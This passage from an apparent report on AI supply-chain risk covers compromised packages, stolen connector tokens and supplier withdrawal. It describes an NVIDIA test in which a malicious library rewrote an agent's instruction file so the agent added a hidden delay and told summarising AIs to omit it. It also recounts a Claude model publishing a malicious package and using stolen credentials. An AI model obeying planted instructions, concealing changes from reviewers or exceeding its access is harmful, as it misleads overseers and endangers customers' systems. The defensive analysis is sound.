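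It may be better to avoid the AI conversion altogether. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that GE Vernova, a power equipment maker, installed at two gas power plants. In an early prototype, a model used PDF printouts that engineers exchange to work out how the control system fitted together. Fu and Gabriel concluded that this added avoidable uncertainty and cost. The installed version instead imports the authoritative export, which ordinary software searches, and the language model only helps interpret questions and explain the evidence. A water company whose inspection reports exist only on paper has no such export, so it would still need a model to read them and someone to compare a sample of the results with the scans.

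## Compromised suppliers of models, software packages and connectors

A company that limits its agent's permissions and checks its records can still install a component that someone has tampered with. Few organisations build an AI system entirely themselves, so most rely on an AI supply chain, which is everything the system needs from outside, including data, models, software packages, connectors, cloud services and updates. An attacker who takes over one supplier can reach many of its customers without breaking into each one.

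### The layers of the supply chain

Most office agents depend on the layers below, whether or not the organisation that uses the agent has heard of them.

| Layer | What it does | What an attacker could gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that determine a model's output | A backdoor in every system that uses the model |
| Agent framework | Passes text to the model and runs the tools it selects | Control of the agent's actions and the keys it uses |
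| Packages | Ready-made code for small jobs, such as handling dates | The ability to run code on any machine that installs them |
| Gateway | Routes requests to one or more models | The text of every request and reply, and the keys for each model |
| Connectors and plug-ins | Link the agent to email, databases and other services | Access to those services with the connector's permissions |
| Instruction files | Hold standing guidance for an agent working on a project | Influence over what the agent does next |
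| Update channels | Deliver new versions of everything above | A way to reach all of a supplier's customers at once |

An organisation's exposure depends on how it uses AI, according to GCSCC's *AI Supply Chain*, a summary of University of Oxford research. A water company that rents a model over the internet never receives the weights and has to trust the supplier to protect them. If it downloads a model instead, it also has to trust whoever published the file.

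Gateways are attractive targets because so much traffic passes through them. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing the AI Agent*, a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, that a compromised gateway library can put malicious code "into the path of every request".

Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to offer tools to a model. Each tool comes with a description in ordinary language, which the model treats as trusted. A supplier, or someone who has taken over its account, can therefore change an agent's behaviour by rewriting a sentence in the description.

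Agents can also load skills, which are small packages of instructions and code for a particular job. The security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the number ESET blocked as malicious rose in the first half of 2026 from about 600 to over 3,000, or roughly one in 300 of those examined. ESET considered another 25,000 or so suspicious. These figures do not measure how many people installed the skills, and the rise may partly reflect a growing number of skills.

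### How trust is passed on

When a company accepts a supplier, it also accepts that supplier's suppliers. Suppose the water company buys a ticket agent. The firm that sells it uses an agent framework, the framework uses a date library, and a volunteer maintains the library in his spare time. The water company has no contract with him and has probably never heard of him, but his code runs on its server, and anyone who steals his password can run their own code there too.

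RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary by Melina Beykou, describes how responsibility becomes blurred in the AI supply chain. Customers may lack the contractual power or technical knowledge to check what is further up the chain, and each supplier can reasonably reply that it is only one link. Everyone then tends to assume that somebody else has checked.

A large number of fairly safe components can add up to a noticeable risk. Suppose the ticket agent has 200 components, and each has a 0.05% chance of being compromised in a given year, or one in 2,000. If the compromises are independent, the chance of at least one is:

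1 − (1 − 0.0005)^200 ≈ 0.095

The company therefore has about a 9.5% chance that at least one component is compromised within a year, and about a 39% chance over five years. The 0.05% is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real rate well.

One person or account often controls many packages, so real compromises are not independent. Suppose ten accounts control 20 of the company's components each, and an attacker has a 0.05% chance of taking over each account. The yearly chance of any compromise falls to about 0.5%, but each takeover compromises 20 components at once. The average number of compromised components per year stays at 0.1. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that one criminal group compromised more than 300 software dependencies (components that other software needs) in a single day.

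A malicious version of a component harms a company only if the company installs it. Suppose the version is available for one hour before someone removes it. A company that updates once a day, at a random time, has about a 4% chance of installing it. A company whose automated systems install a fresh copy every half hour will certainly install it. How often a company installs components can therefore matter as much as how many it uses.

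### Stolen keys from a chat agent

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites. Many of them connected Drift to their records at Salesforce, a cloud service for managing customers. Each connection used an access token, which let Drift open the records without a person logging in.

Salesloft confirmed that intruders were in its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to copy data from the customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

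The tokens were valid, so the attackers did not need a flaw in Salesforce. Customers also learned about the theft slowly. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft announced a security issue on 20 August and asked customers to reconnect Drift, without saying that anyone had stolen tokens. Google issued its warning six days later.

Some of the stolen records were support cases, which are much like IT tickets. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) describes how the thieves searched the data for keys to Amazon's cloud and to Snowflake, a data storage service. Such keys can let thieves who steal from one service get into several others. The thieves also got into a small number of Google email accounts through a separate Drift connection. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* therefore advises customers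 to replace every key connected to Drift, including those for services other than Salesforce.

The Drift theft is relevant to back-office AI because an assistant is more useful when it has more connections, and each connection needs a key that the supplier may hold. The thieves did not have to mislead Drift's language model, and the same theft could have happened with an ordinary web form that had the same access to Salesforce.

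### Malicious versions of trusted packages

Developers share packages through public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A program set to install the latest version of a package normally gets whatever the package's publisher released most recently, so anyone who takes over the publisher's account can distribute malicious code. Malicious npm packages made up 87% of the registry threats that CrowdStrike identified in the first half of 2026.

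LiteLLM is a gateway package that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, someone published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says these versions appear to have contained code to collect cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and send them to an outside address. Some agent frameworks install LiteLLM automatically, so people who had never chosen it could still receive it. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image were safe because it specified exact versions of its components.

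The attacker probably got in through a security tool. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, say they believe LiteLLM's build system automatically installed a compromised copy of Trivy, a program that scans software for weaknesses. Every step of the build, including the scan, could read the system's long-lived publishing keys.

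Sources disagree about how long the attack lasted. LiteLLM says that PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes, but Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the block at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first malicious release at 10:39. The longer period is more plausible, because the same timeline puts the company FutureSearch's discovery of the problem at 11:48, more than an hour after that release. FutureSearch was also still adding to its warning, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), at 12:30. It noticed the malware because a mistake in the code crashed a machine, so a more careful attacker might have gone undetected for longer.

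The malware in the Mini Shai-Hulud attacks spread itself by stealing developers' credentials and using them to publish infected versions of more packages. The attacks began on 29 April 2026, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. On 11 May they reached TanStack, a collection of packages for building websites. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, one of which is downloaded more than 12.7 million times a week.

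*Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) lists AI software among the other victims, including a package from the French AI company Mistral. SC Media reports more than 170 compromised packages with over 518 million downloads in total. The download figure presumably covers all versions of those packages, so far fewer copies would have been infected.

OpenAI was among the companies that installed an infected package. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' computers and took a limited number of credentials from the company's code repositories. Those repositories also contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to prove that its apps are genuine. OpenAI replaced the certificates and asked Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered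 its software.

A related wave, called Miasma, followed within weeks. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces it to a malicious code-editor extension that let an intruder take over a GitHub account. On 29 May the intruder began adding malicious code to 32 packages that Red Hat, a software company, uses to build a web console. Red Hat checked its records of the components in each product and found none of the infected versions. It also released no new version of the console while the infected versions were available.

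The Miasma worm led to the closure of 73 Microsoft code repositories. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* describes planted files that ran when a developer opened the project in a coding agent such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, even if the developer installed no package. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that the exact extent of the breach was unclear, so the number of infected repositories may not be 73.

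On 17 June an attacker tampered with Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. Microsoft (2026) found that the attacker had taken over one maintainer's account and used it to add a fake date library to more than 140 packages. The fake closely resembled a library with 57 million weekly downloads. The fake library's publisher released a harmless version first and a malicious one 18 hours later. The Mastra versions that relied on it appeared 19 minutes after that. The malicious code ran during installation, so developers who installed a package could lose credentials even if they never used it.

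CrowdStrike counts 131 altered packages in the Mastra attack, and SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack* gives 141, with about 8 million combined weekly downloads. Microsoft and CrowdStrike both attribute the attack to North Korea but use different names for the group responsible. SiliconANGLE reports that the group approached a Mastra employee on LinkedIn and then arranged a video call.

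According to Microsoft, the group mainly wants cryptocurrency, and its malware searched browsers for 166 kinds of digital wallet. The malware could also run any command the attackers sent, and on some computers they installed a second program that gave them lasting control. The same access to a defence contractor's computer would be useful to a spy.

In all of these cases, investigators describe stolen credentials and data, but no damage to physical equipment. The cases are good evidence that attackers can get into AI software through its suppliers. They are weaker evidence of a risk to infrastructure, because a stolen credential endangers a water company, for example, only if it gives access to one of the company's important systems.

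### Packages that install themselves

In 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5 created a malicious Python package and published it on the public PyPI registry while pursuing a fictional target in a cyber security test, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628*. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the model's internet access to a mistake in the set-up of an outside company's test environment.

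The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that "routinely installs Python packages and scans them for malware" (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). The package sent credentials from the scanner to the model, which used them to get into more of the company's systems.

The security company's scanner installed the package to check whether it was trustworthy, and installing a package can run its code. No one at the company had to decide to trust the package first. The compromised copy of Trivy reached LiteLLM in a similar way, through an automatic process meant to improve security. A scanner has to handle dangerous software, but it can do so on a machine that holds no credentials for other systems.

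Automation also limited the damage, because other automated scanners got the package removed. Anthropic found this incident and two others only after searching about 141,000 records of past tests, and it later found a fourth in records that the search had missed.

Fifteen systems is a small number, but this package was new and had no regular users. The Mastra packages have about 8 million downloads a week, or nearly 48,000 an hour on average. Many of those are repeat downloads by the same automated systems, so the number of computers would be lower.

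### A library that rewrote an agent's instructions

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex look for project instructions in a file called AGENTS.md. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious dependency replaced that file.

NVIDIA's testers wrote a small program that printed a greeting, and made it depend on a library they had built for the attack. They then asked the Codex agent to change the greeting. When the library ran, it detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote a new instruction file. The agent followed these instructions and added a five-minute delay to the program, along with a comment containing an instruction for any AI tool summarising the change to leave out the delay. The attack worked even though the agent had no internet access.

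An AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page reports that OpenAI acknowledged the finding but concluded that it does not significantly increase the risk from a compromised dependency. This objection is strong because the library was already running its own code in the project and could presumably have added the delay directly. NVIDIA accepts that the attacker needs this access before the attack can begin.

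The instruction file adds more risk when the agent has permissions that the library's code lacks. For example, library code running on a temporary build machine may be unable to propose a change to the company's main code, but the agent can, and its colleagues expect it to. If the agent follows the file's instructions, it submits the malicious change for review under its own name, with a summary that describes something else. This is another confused deputy problem, and the extra risk depends on the agent's access.

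Real attackers have also used similar files. The Red Hat intruder altered configuration files to infect other developers who opened the same folders. It would therefore be sensible to review changes to an agent's instruction file as carefully as changes to code.

### Four defences, step by step

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An AI-BOM extends the list to models, training data and other AI components. For the water company's ticket agent, it would work like this:

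1. When the supplier builds the agent, a tool records each component's name, version and origin, usually with a hash.
2. The supplier sends the list to the water company with every release.
3. The water company stores the list and notes which of its machines run the agent.
4. When someone announces that a version of LiteLLM is malicious, the company searches its lists for that version and finds the affected machines.

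A software bill of materials (SBOM) can save days of searching, although it does not block anything. Without one, a company might not know that its ticket agent contained LiteLLM. RUSI's commentary notes that the US government recognised the importance of SBOMs in 2021, and that AI makes them harder to keep accurate because suppliers continuously update services outside the customer's control. An SBOM may therefore be wrong within a month.

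Version names also make vulnerable AI software harder to find. Yang and colleagues explain that tools for finding vulnerable software rely on version numbers that can be put in order. Some AI projects use build codes such as "b7824", and others offer a version called "latest" whose contents change over time. An entry reading "latest" does not identify the code the company installed.

Signing is a way to check who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since:

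1. The publisher calculates a hash of the finished package.
2. It uses a secret key to produce a signature from the hash.
3. The customer's computer calculates the hash again and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.
4. If they do not match, the computer refuses to install the package.

Some publishers also attach provenance, a signed record of which build system produced the package and from what source code. Either method helps customers only if their computers reject packages that lack a valid signature or record.

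Pinning means telling a computer exactly which version of each component to install:

1. A developer chooses a version of every component, including the components' own dependencies.
2. A file records each version, preferably with its hash, because someone who controls a package's account may be able to move a version name to different code.
3. The installer accepts only those files and ignores newer releases.
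4. A person or tool proposes an update, and the company adopts it after a waiting period.

An approved registry is an organisation's own store of packages. Staff check each package before copying it in. The organisation's computers install software only from this store, so they can't install a new package from PyPI until someone approves it.

### Which attacks they would have stopped

The table assumes that a customer had fully set up each defence before the attack, and that pinning included a waiting period of several days.

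| Case | Bill of materials | Signature or provenance check | Pinned versions | Approved registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift tokens | No | No | No | No |
| LiteLLM | No, but it would find affected systems | Yes, if the attacker could not also get the signing key | Yes | Yes, if staff had not approved the new version |
| TanStack | No, but it would find affected systems | No | Yes | Yes, if staff had not approved the new version |
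| Red Hat packages | No, but it would find affected systems | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if staff had not approved the new version |
| Microsoft repositories | No | Unclear | Only for developers using an older copy | Only if it also covered code repositories |
| Mastra | No, but it would find affected systems | Yes, if it required the usual build system | Yes | Yes, if staff had not approved the new version |
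| Claude's package | No | No | Yes, but not on the scanner | Yes, but not on the scanner |

Provenance checks would have worked well against the Mastra attack. Microsoft noticed that Mastra's automated build system had published the earlier versions, while someone had published the malicious ones by hand. An installer that required a provenance record from the usual system would have rejected them. But the TanStack attackers used TanStack's own release system, so their malicious packages came with valid provenance. CybelAngel calls this the first documented case of its kind on npm.

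Something similar seems to have happened at Red Hat. Linuxiac's *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* reports that the infected packages came through the official automated publishing route, which uses short-lived credentials instead of a stored key. iTnews' *'Miasma' worm infests Red Hat npm packages* also describes an attacker using a compromised token to get around this protection. Signatures and provenance can show that a package came from the official source even when an attacker has compromised that source.

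If LiteLLM had kept its signing key with its publishing keys, the attacker could have signed the malicious versions too. The theft from OpenAI shows that signing certificates are also worth stealing. LiteLLM has signed its ready-to-run images since the attack, but the attacker had used its PyPI packages. Dholakia and Jaff also plan to replace stored PyPI keys with temporary ones.

Pinning has the best record in these cases. LiteLLM users who had pinned an older version were safe, and so were Mastra users who stayed on earlier versions. After an attack on another package, Axios, OpenAI had started to block newly released packages. It says this setting would have prevented the download, but the two computers had not received it yet.

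A one-day wait would have been enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM versions, which LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted by the end of the same day. It might have been too short for the Red Hat attack, because the intruder was active from 29 May and the company didn't disclose the attack until 1 June.

Waiting also delays genuine security fixes, so the company needs a way to approve an urgent one early. If everyone waited a week, fewer people would be using a new version during that week, and discovering bad versions would depend more on scanners. LiteLLM's customers benefited because FutureSearch installed the bad version quickly.

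An approved registry would have kept Claude's package off ordinary office computers, since nobody had a reason to approve it. A malware scanner cannot use the same rule because it has to examine unapproved packages, so isolating the scanner is a better safeguard. The registry itself also needs protection. During the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents exploited OpenAI's own internal package store, according to SC Media.

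None of the four defences would have stopped the Drift theft, because the customers did not install anything malicious. A list of connected services would at least have shown each customer which keys to cancel. To prevent the theft, Salesloft would have had to protect the tokens better, and customers could have reduced the harm by giving Drift less access.

### Why a list cannot reveal a backdoor in a model

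An AI-BOM can list a model's name, version, supplier, hash and training data, and all of these entries can be accurate even if the model has a backdoor. For example, an attacker might mix a few hundred poisoned documents into the training text, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The AI-BOM could correctly name the collection that contains those documents, but someone would still have to find them.

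The hash does not help much either, because a match shows only that the water company received the file its supplier released. If a developer trained a model once on clean text and once with 250 poisoned documents added, the two files would have different hashes, but two training runs on clean text would normally produce different hashes too.

Ordinary software is easier to check than a model because people can read its source code. LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the code they were supposed to come from, and all 20 matched. Microsoft found that the malicious Mastra release had an extra dependency with no corresponding change in the project's code. A model's weights are billions of numbers with no comparable source code to read, and nobody has a reliable way to find a hidden behaviour by inspecting them. Retraining the model on the same data would be very expensive and might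 reproduce the backdoor.

The Hugging Face platform hosted more than 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to RUSI's commentary, and developers often build new models from existing ones. If researchers find a backdoor in one of these models, an AI-BOM could show a company whether its assistant uses that model or one built from it, but the company would first have to hear about the backdoor. The Oxford researchers interviewed people from the main bill-of-materials initiatives and identified the lack of a global repository of AI vulnerabilities as one of the main obstacles. They describe bills of materials as "necessary but not sufficient".

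## Single points of failure, shared faults and withdrawn services

A supplier can harm its customers even if nobody tampers with its product, because the service may stop working or a customer may have to stop using it. The damage then depends on what the customer can still do without the service.

### Ways to depend on a supplier

A single point of failure is one component whose loss stops a whole service. If the water company's register of user accounts goes down, nobody can log in to the maintenance database, even though the database is working.

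A common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several apparently separate components fail. Suppose the company buys a ticket assistant from each of two firms, and both assistants run in the same data centre. If one assistant's software breaks, the other can cover for it, but a power cut at the data centre stops both.

Supplier concentration means that many organisations rely on the same few suppliers. For example, 40 water companies might use the same AI agent to handle IT tickets, and each might employ enough technicians to manage without it for a day. Each company would be fairly well prepared, but if the agent failed for a week, all 40 would try to hire the same contractors.

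Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier is so difficult or expensive that a customer stays with one it would rather drop. A company that has written 300 automated procedures in one supplier's format is locked in even if the service has never failed. It will notice when the supplier doubles the price or changes its terms. A second data centre can keep the service running through a power cut, but the company would still have to rewrite its procedures to change supplier.

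### How a convenience becomes a dependency

When the water company first installs its agent, it can switch the agent off and lose only some time. Suppose the company receives 600 tickets a day and has twelve technicians who can each close 50. The agent starts handling 480 of the tickets. Over the next two years, eight technicians leave, and the company sees no reason to replace them. The other four can close 200 tickets a day, which is plenty for the 120 that still reach them.

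If the agent then stops, all 600 tickets reach the four technicians and the backlog grows by 400 a day. After five days, 2,000 people are waiting.

Lost skills and permissions are harder to notice than lost staff. The remaining technicians may never have added anyone to the maintenance system's access list by hand, and the written procedure may show screens from an old version. The security team may also have removed the technicians' right to change accounts because they no longer used it. Removing unused rights is good practice because it limits the harm from a stolen password, but it could leave nobody able to do the agent's job.

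The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away the routine practice that keeps people skilled, but people must still take over when something has gone wrong and the work is hardest.

Defence writer Michael Aaron Cody argues in Small Wars Journal's *Corporate AI as the Military's Weakest Link* (2026) that temporary allowances for AI become standard practice, which people then stop noticing. Some managers are speeding this up. An official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff must run work through AI at least once before bringing it to him, because he wants them to learn the tool. His rule is evidence of a habit, but finding out whether anyone has lost the ability to work without AI would require testing them without it.

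Contracts can fall behind in the same way. *AI in defence*, by lawyers at Hogan Lovells, describes a fictional British military tool called Raven Assist, which sorts sensor data. The contract forbids using it to select targets and lets the supplier suspend the service if the customer does so. At first the tool supports analysis and training. Users then begin to rely on it closer to live missions, and a contractor feeds its output into another system. When the supplier learns that this output helped direct a drone, it can suspend a tool that the customer may no longer be able to do without.

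### The beta factor

Engineers often protect a service by duplicating equipment. The beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming introduced in 1975, estimates how much protection the second unit adds when some failures have a shared cause.

Suppose each of two assistants fails on a fraction Q of cases. A fraction β (beta) of those failures comes from causes that affect both assistants, and the rest are independent. Both then fail with a probability of about:

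P = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term is the shared failures. The second is the chance that both assistants happen to fail separately on the same case.

If each assistant fails on 1% of cases and the failures are fully independent, β is zero and P is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If 10% of each assistant's failures have a shared cause:

P = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.11%

That is about eleven times as often. The table applies the formula to a help desk with 10,000 tickets a day.

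| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both assistants fail | Tickets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 2 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 11 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 50 |
| 100% | 1% | 100 |

At a β of 10%, shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of the double failures. If those causes also affect a third assistant, adding it would only reduce the rate at which all the assistants fail together from 0.108% to 0.100%. The company would gain more by finding out what the assistants have in common.

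The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables everything at once. β is also hard to know in advance. Engineers have decades of records for valves and pumps, and commonly assume a β of a few per cent, sometimes 10%, but there are no comparable records for AI assistants.

### Errors that models share

Two products from different firms can rely on the same language model. If a water company buys a ticket assistant from one firm and a backup from another, and both use the same model, an outage at the model's supplier stops both, and an update that makes the model worse at reading part numbers affects both. The second product is a backup only for faults in the first firm's own software, such as a broken connector.

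Choosing products with different models helps, but probably less than buyers expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening test. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

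Goel and colleagues reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They developed a measure of similarity that accounts for how often two accurate models agree because both are right. Even with this adjustment, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

The 60% figure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It can't be used as a value for β, which is about how often they fail together. The figure matters most to a company that uses one model to check another and accepts any answer they agree on. If it held for the company's tickets, the check would miss 60% of the cases where both models were wrong. Most of the research uses exam-style questions with fixed answers, so the rate for real tickets could be higher or lower.

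An attacker can also cause several models to fail in the same way. Gray Swan's competition showed that a prompt injection that works on one model often works on others, so if a company asks a second model to check a suspicious ticket, the same text may mislead both.

### Outages outside AI

A fault in shared software can spread widely without an attack. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update for a program that protects Windows computers. The update's rules required 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20, and the mismatch crashed the computer. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, which analyses cloud risk for insurers, estimated that the failure directly cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding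 Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Repairs took days, because many of the computers could not start and somebody had to fix each one by hand.

Amazon's cloud business had a failure in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. According to Amazon's account, two automated programs that maintain internet addresses interfered with each other and left the address of a widely used database service blank. Customers' software could not find the database for almost three hours. Other Amazon services relied on that database, so problems continued for most of the day. The failure affected services including the website of HMRC, the British tax authority, even though the fault was on another continent. It also affected Perplexity, an AI search service. Perplexity offers models from several competing companies, but that choice did not help its users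 because the service itself depended on Amazon's cloud.

A month later, on 18 November, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users. A company that used one as its main assistant and the other as its backup could have lost both.

AI services are also vulnerable to a single faulty update or a hidden shared supplier. Faults may be easier to repair, because a supplier that runs a model on its own computers can restore the old version for everyone without visiting any machines. They may also be much harder to notice, because a model that has become slightly worse at sorting tickets still produces output.

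There is far less evidence about how AI outages affect public services. ChatGPT was unavailable or unreliable for much of 10 June 2025, which OpenAI attributed to a routine server update, but there does not seem to be a well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of an AI outage stopping a public service. Perhaps few services depend on AI that heavily yet. It is also possible that nobody records the effects, since a department that finishes a report late because it lost its drafting assistant for a day would not log the delay as an incident.

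### The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic

The best-documented withdrawal of an AI model began with a disagreement over contract terms. The US military had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was the first advanced AI company with tools in agencies that do classified work, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

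On 26 February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected what the Pentagon called its final offer. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave them six months to phase the products out. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. His post, quoted in WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*, also barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Pentagon confirmed on 5 March that it had formally notified the company, a step that Fortune (2026) called unprecedented. The label normally applies to firms linked to hostile countries.

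The Pentagon's main argument was that it should decide how to use the tools it buys, following its own procedures. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports its view that surveillance and autonomous weapons involve many grey areas, and that the military cannot argue each case with a private company. Officials also feared that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and that people might die as a result. As evidence, they said that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a possible operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Government lawyers added that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against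 Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Amodei said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms. In court, the company argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety and had not given it a proper chance to respond. It also argued that the law was meant for suppliers with malicious intent, and nobody had shown that Anthropic had any. The company had since resolved the refusals that the government complained about.

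There were two lawsuits because the Pentagon had used two laws. One, section 3252 of the US military code, covers the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under that law and found it was unconstitutional retaliation. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), refers to "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under that law by two votes to one. The majority held that the law does not require malice, and that the Pentagon had acted because the contract talks failed. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

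Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The court relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The law firm objects that this reasoning could cover almost any supplier, such as a cloud company that threatens to cut off a non-paying customer. The objection seems fair, because nearly every software supplier can change its product. The Pentagon's worry about refusals is also understandable, since a model trained to decline certain requests may decline one its owner urgently needs.

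The FASCSA designation was still in force on 20 November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling also stands, but it does not lift the FASCSA designation.

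### How long the replacement took

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. After a public backlash, OpenAI added surveillance limits like those Anthropic had wanted, so changing suppliers did not entirely remove the original problem.

Removing Claude was much slower. The first deadline was 27 August. A memo of 6 March from the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. An almost identical memo of 2 April, obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), moved it to 29 September. The affected systems included those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to CBS News. Davies could also grant exemptions for critical work where "no viable alternative exists", as Reuters' *Pentagon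 opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports.

On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC the delay showed that such tools are "not just plug and play".

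Accounts of the last few months conflict. Michael said that Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, had moved to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department was still using it the week before the October announcement. Michael had an interest in describing a smooth transition, and the sources were mostly anonymous, so it is hard to tell which account is right. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply-chain work. His answer, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), is narrower than the department's earlier statement and may not rule out other uses.

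There seems to be no public figure for how much money or staff time the department spent on the change. The change may also have had benefits, since Michael says Maven's users prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT and find Grok much faster. He also concedes that the Pentagon was wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", whichever company supplied it.

Contractors had less control over the timing. Within days of the order, Capital Brief quoted an investor who said his defence companies were already replacing Claude. Under the FASCSA designation, a contractor may have to find every use of Anthropic's products in its government work, including indirect uses through other software, and stop them if the department tells it to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that whether this covers a contractor's ordinary administration depends on the case. A firm that makes vehicle parts for the army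 might therefore have to check whether its invoice software uses Claude.

An ordinary office would probably need less than the 220 days to switch models, because it has fewer classified systems and less to move. But the Pentagon, as the customer, could set the deadline, postpone it twice and keep the old model running in the meantime. A water company whose supplier goes bankrupt may not be able to delay the switch or keep using the old model until it is ready.

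### Remedies and their costs

A second supplier is the most obvious remedy. If one assistant is unavailable 1% of the time, the company is without it for about 88 hours a year. If the company adds a second assistant and 10% of each one's outages also affect the other (a β of 10%), the beta-factor model gives about nine and a half hours a year with neither. If the outages were completely independent, it would be less than one hour.

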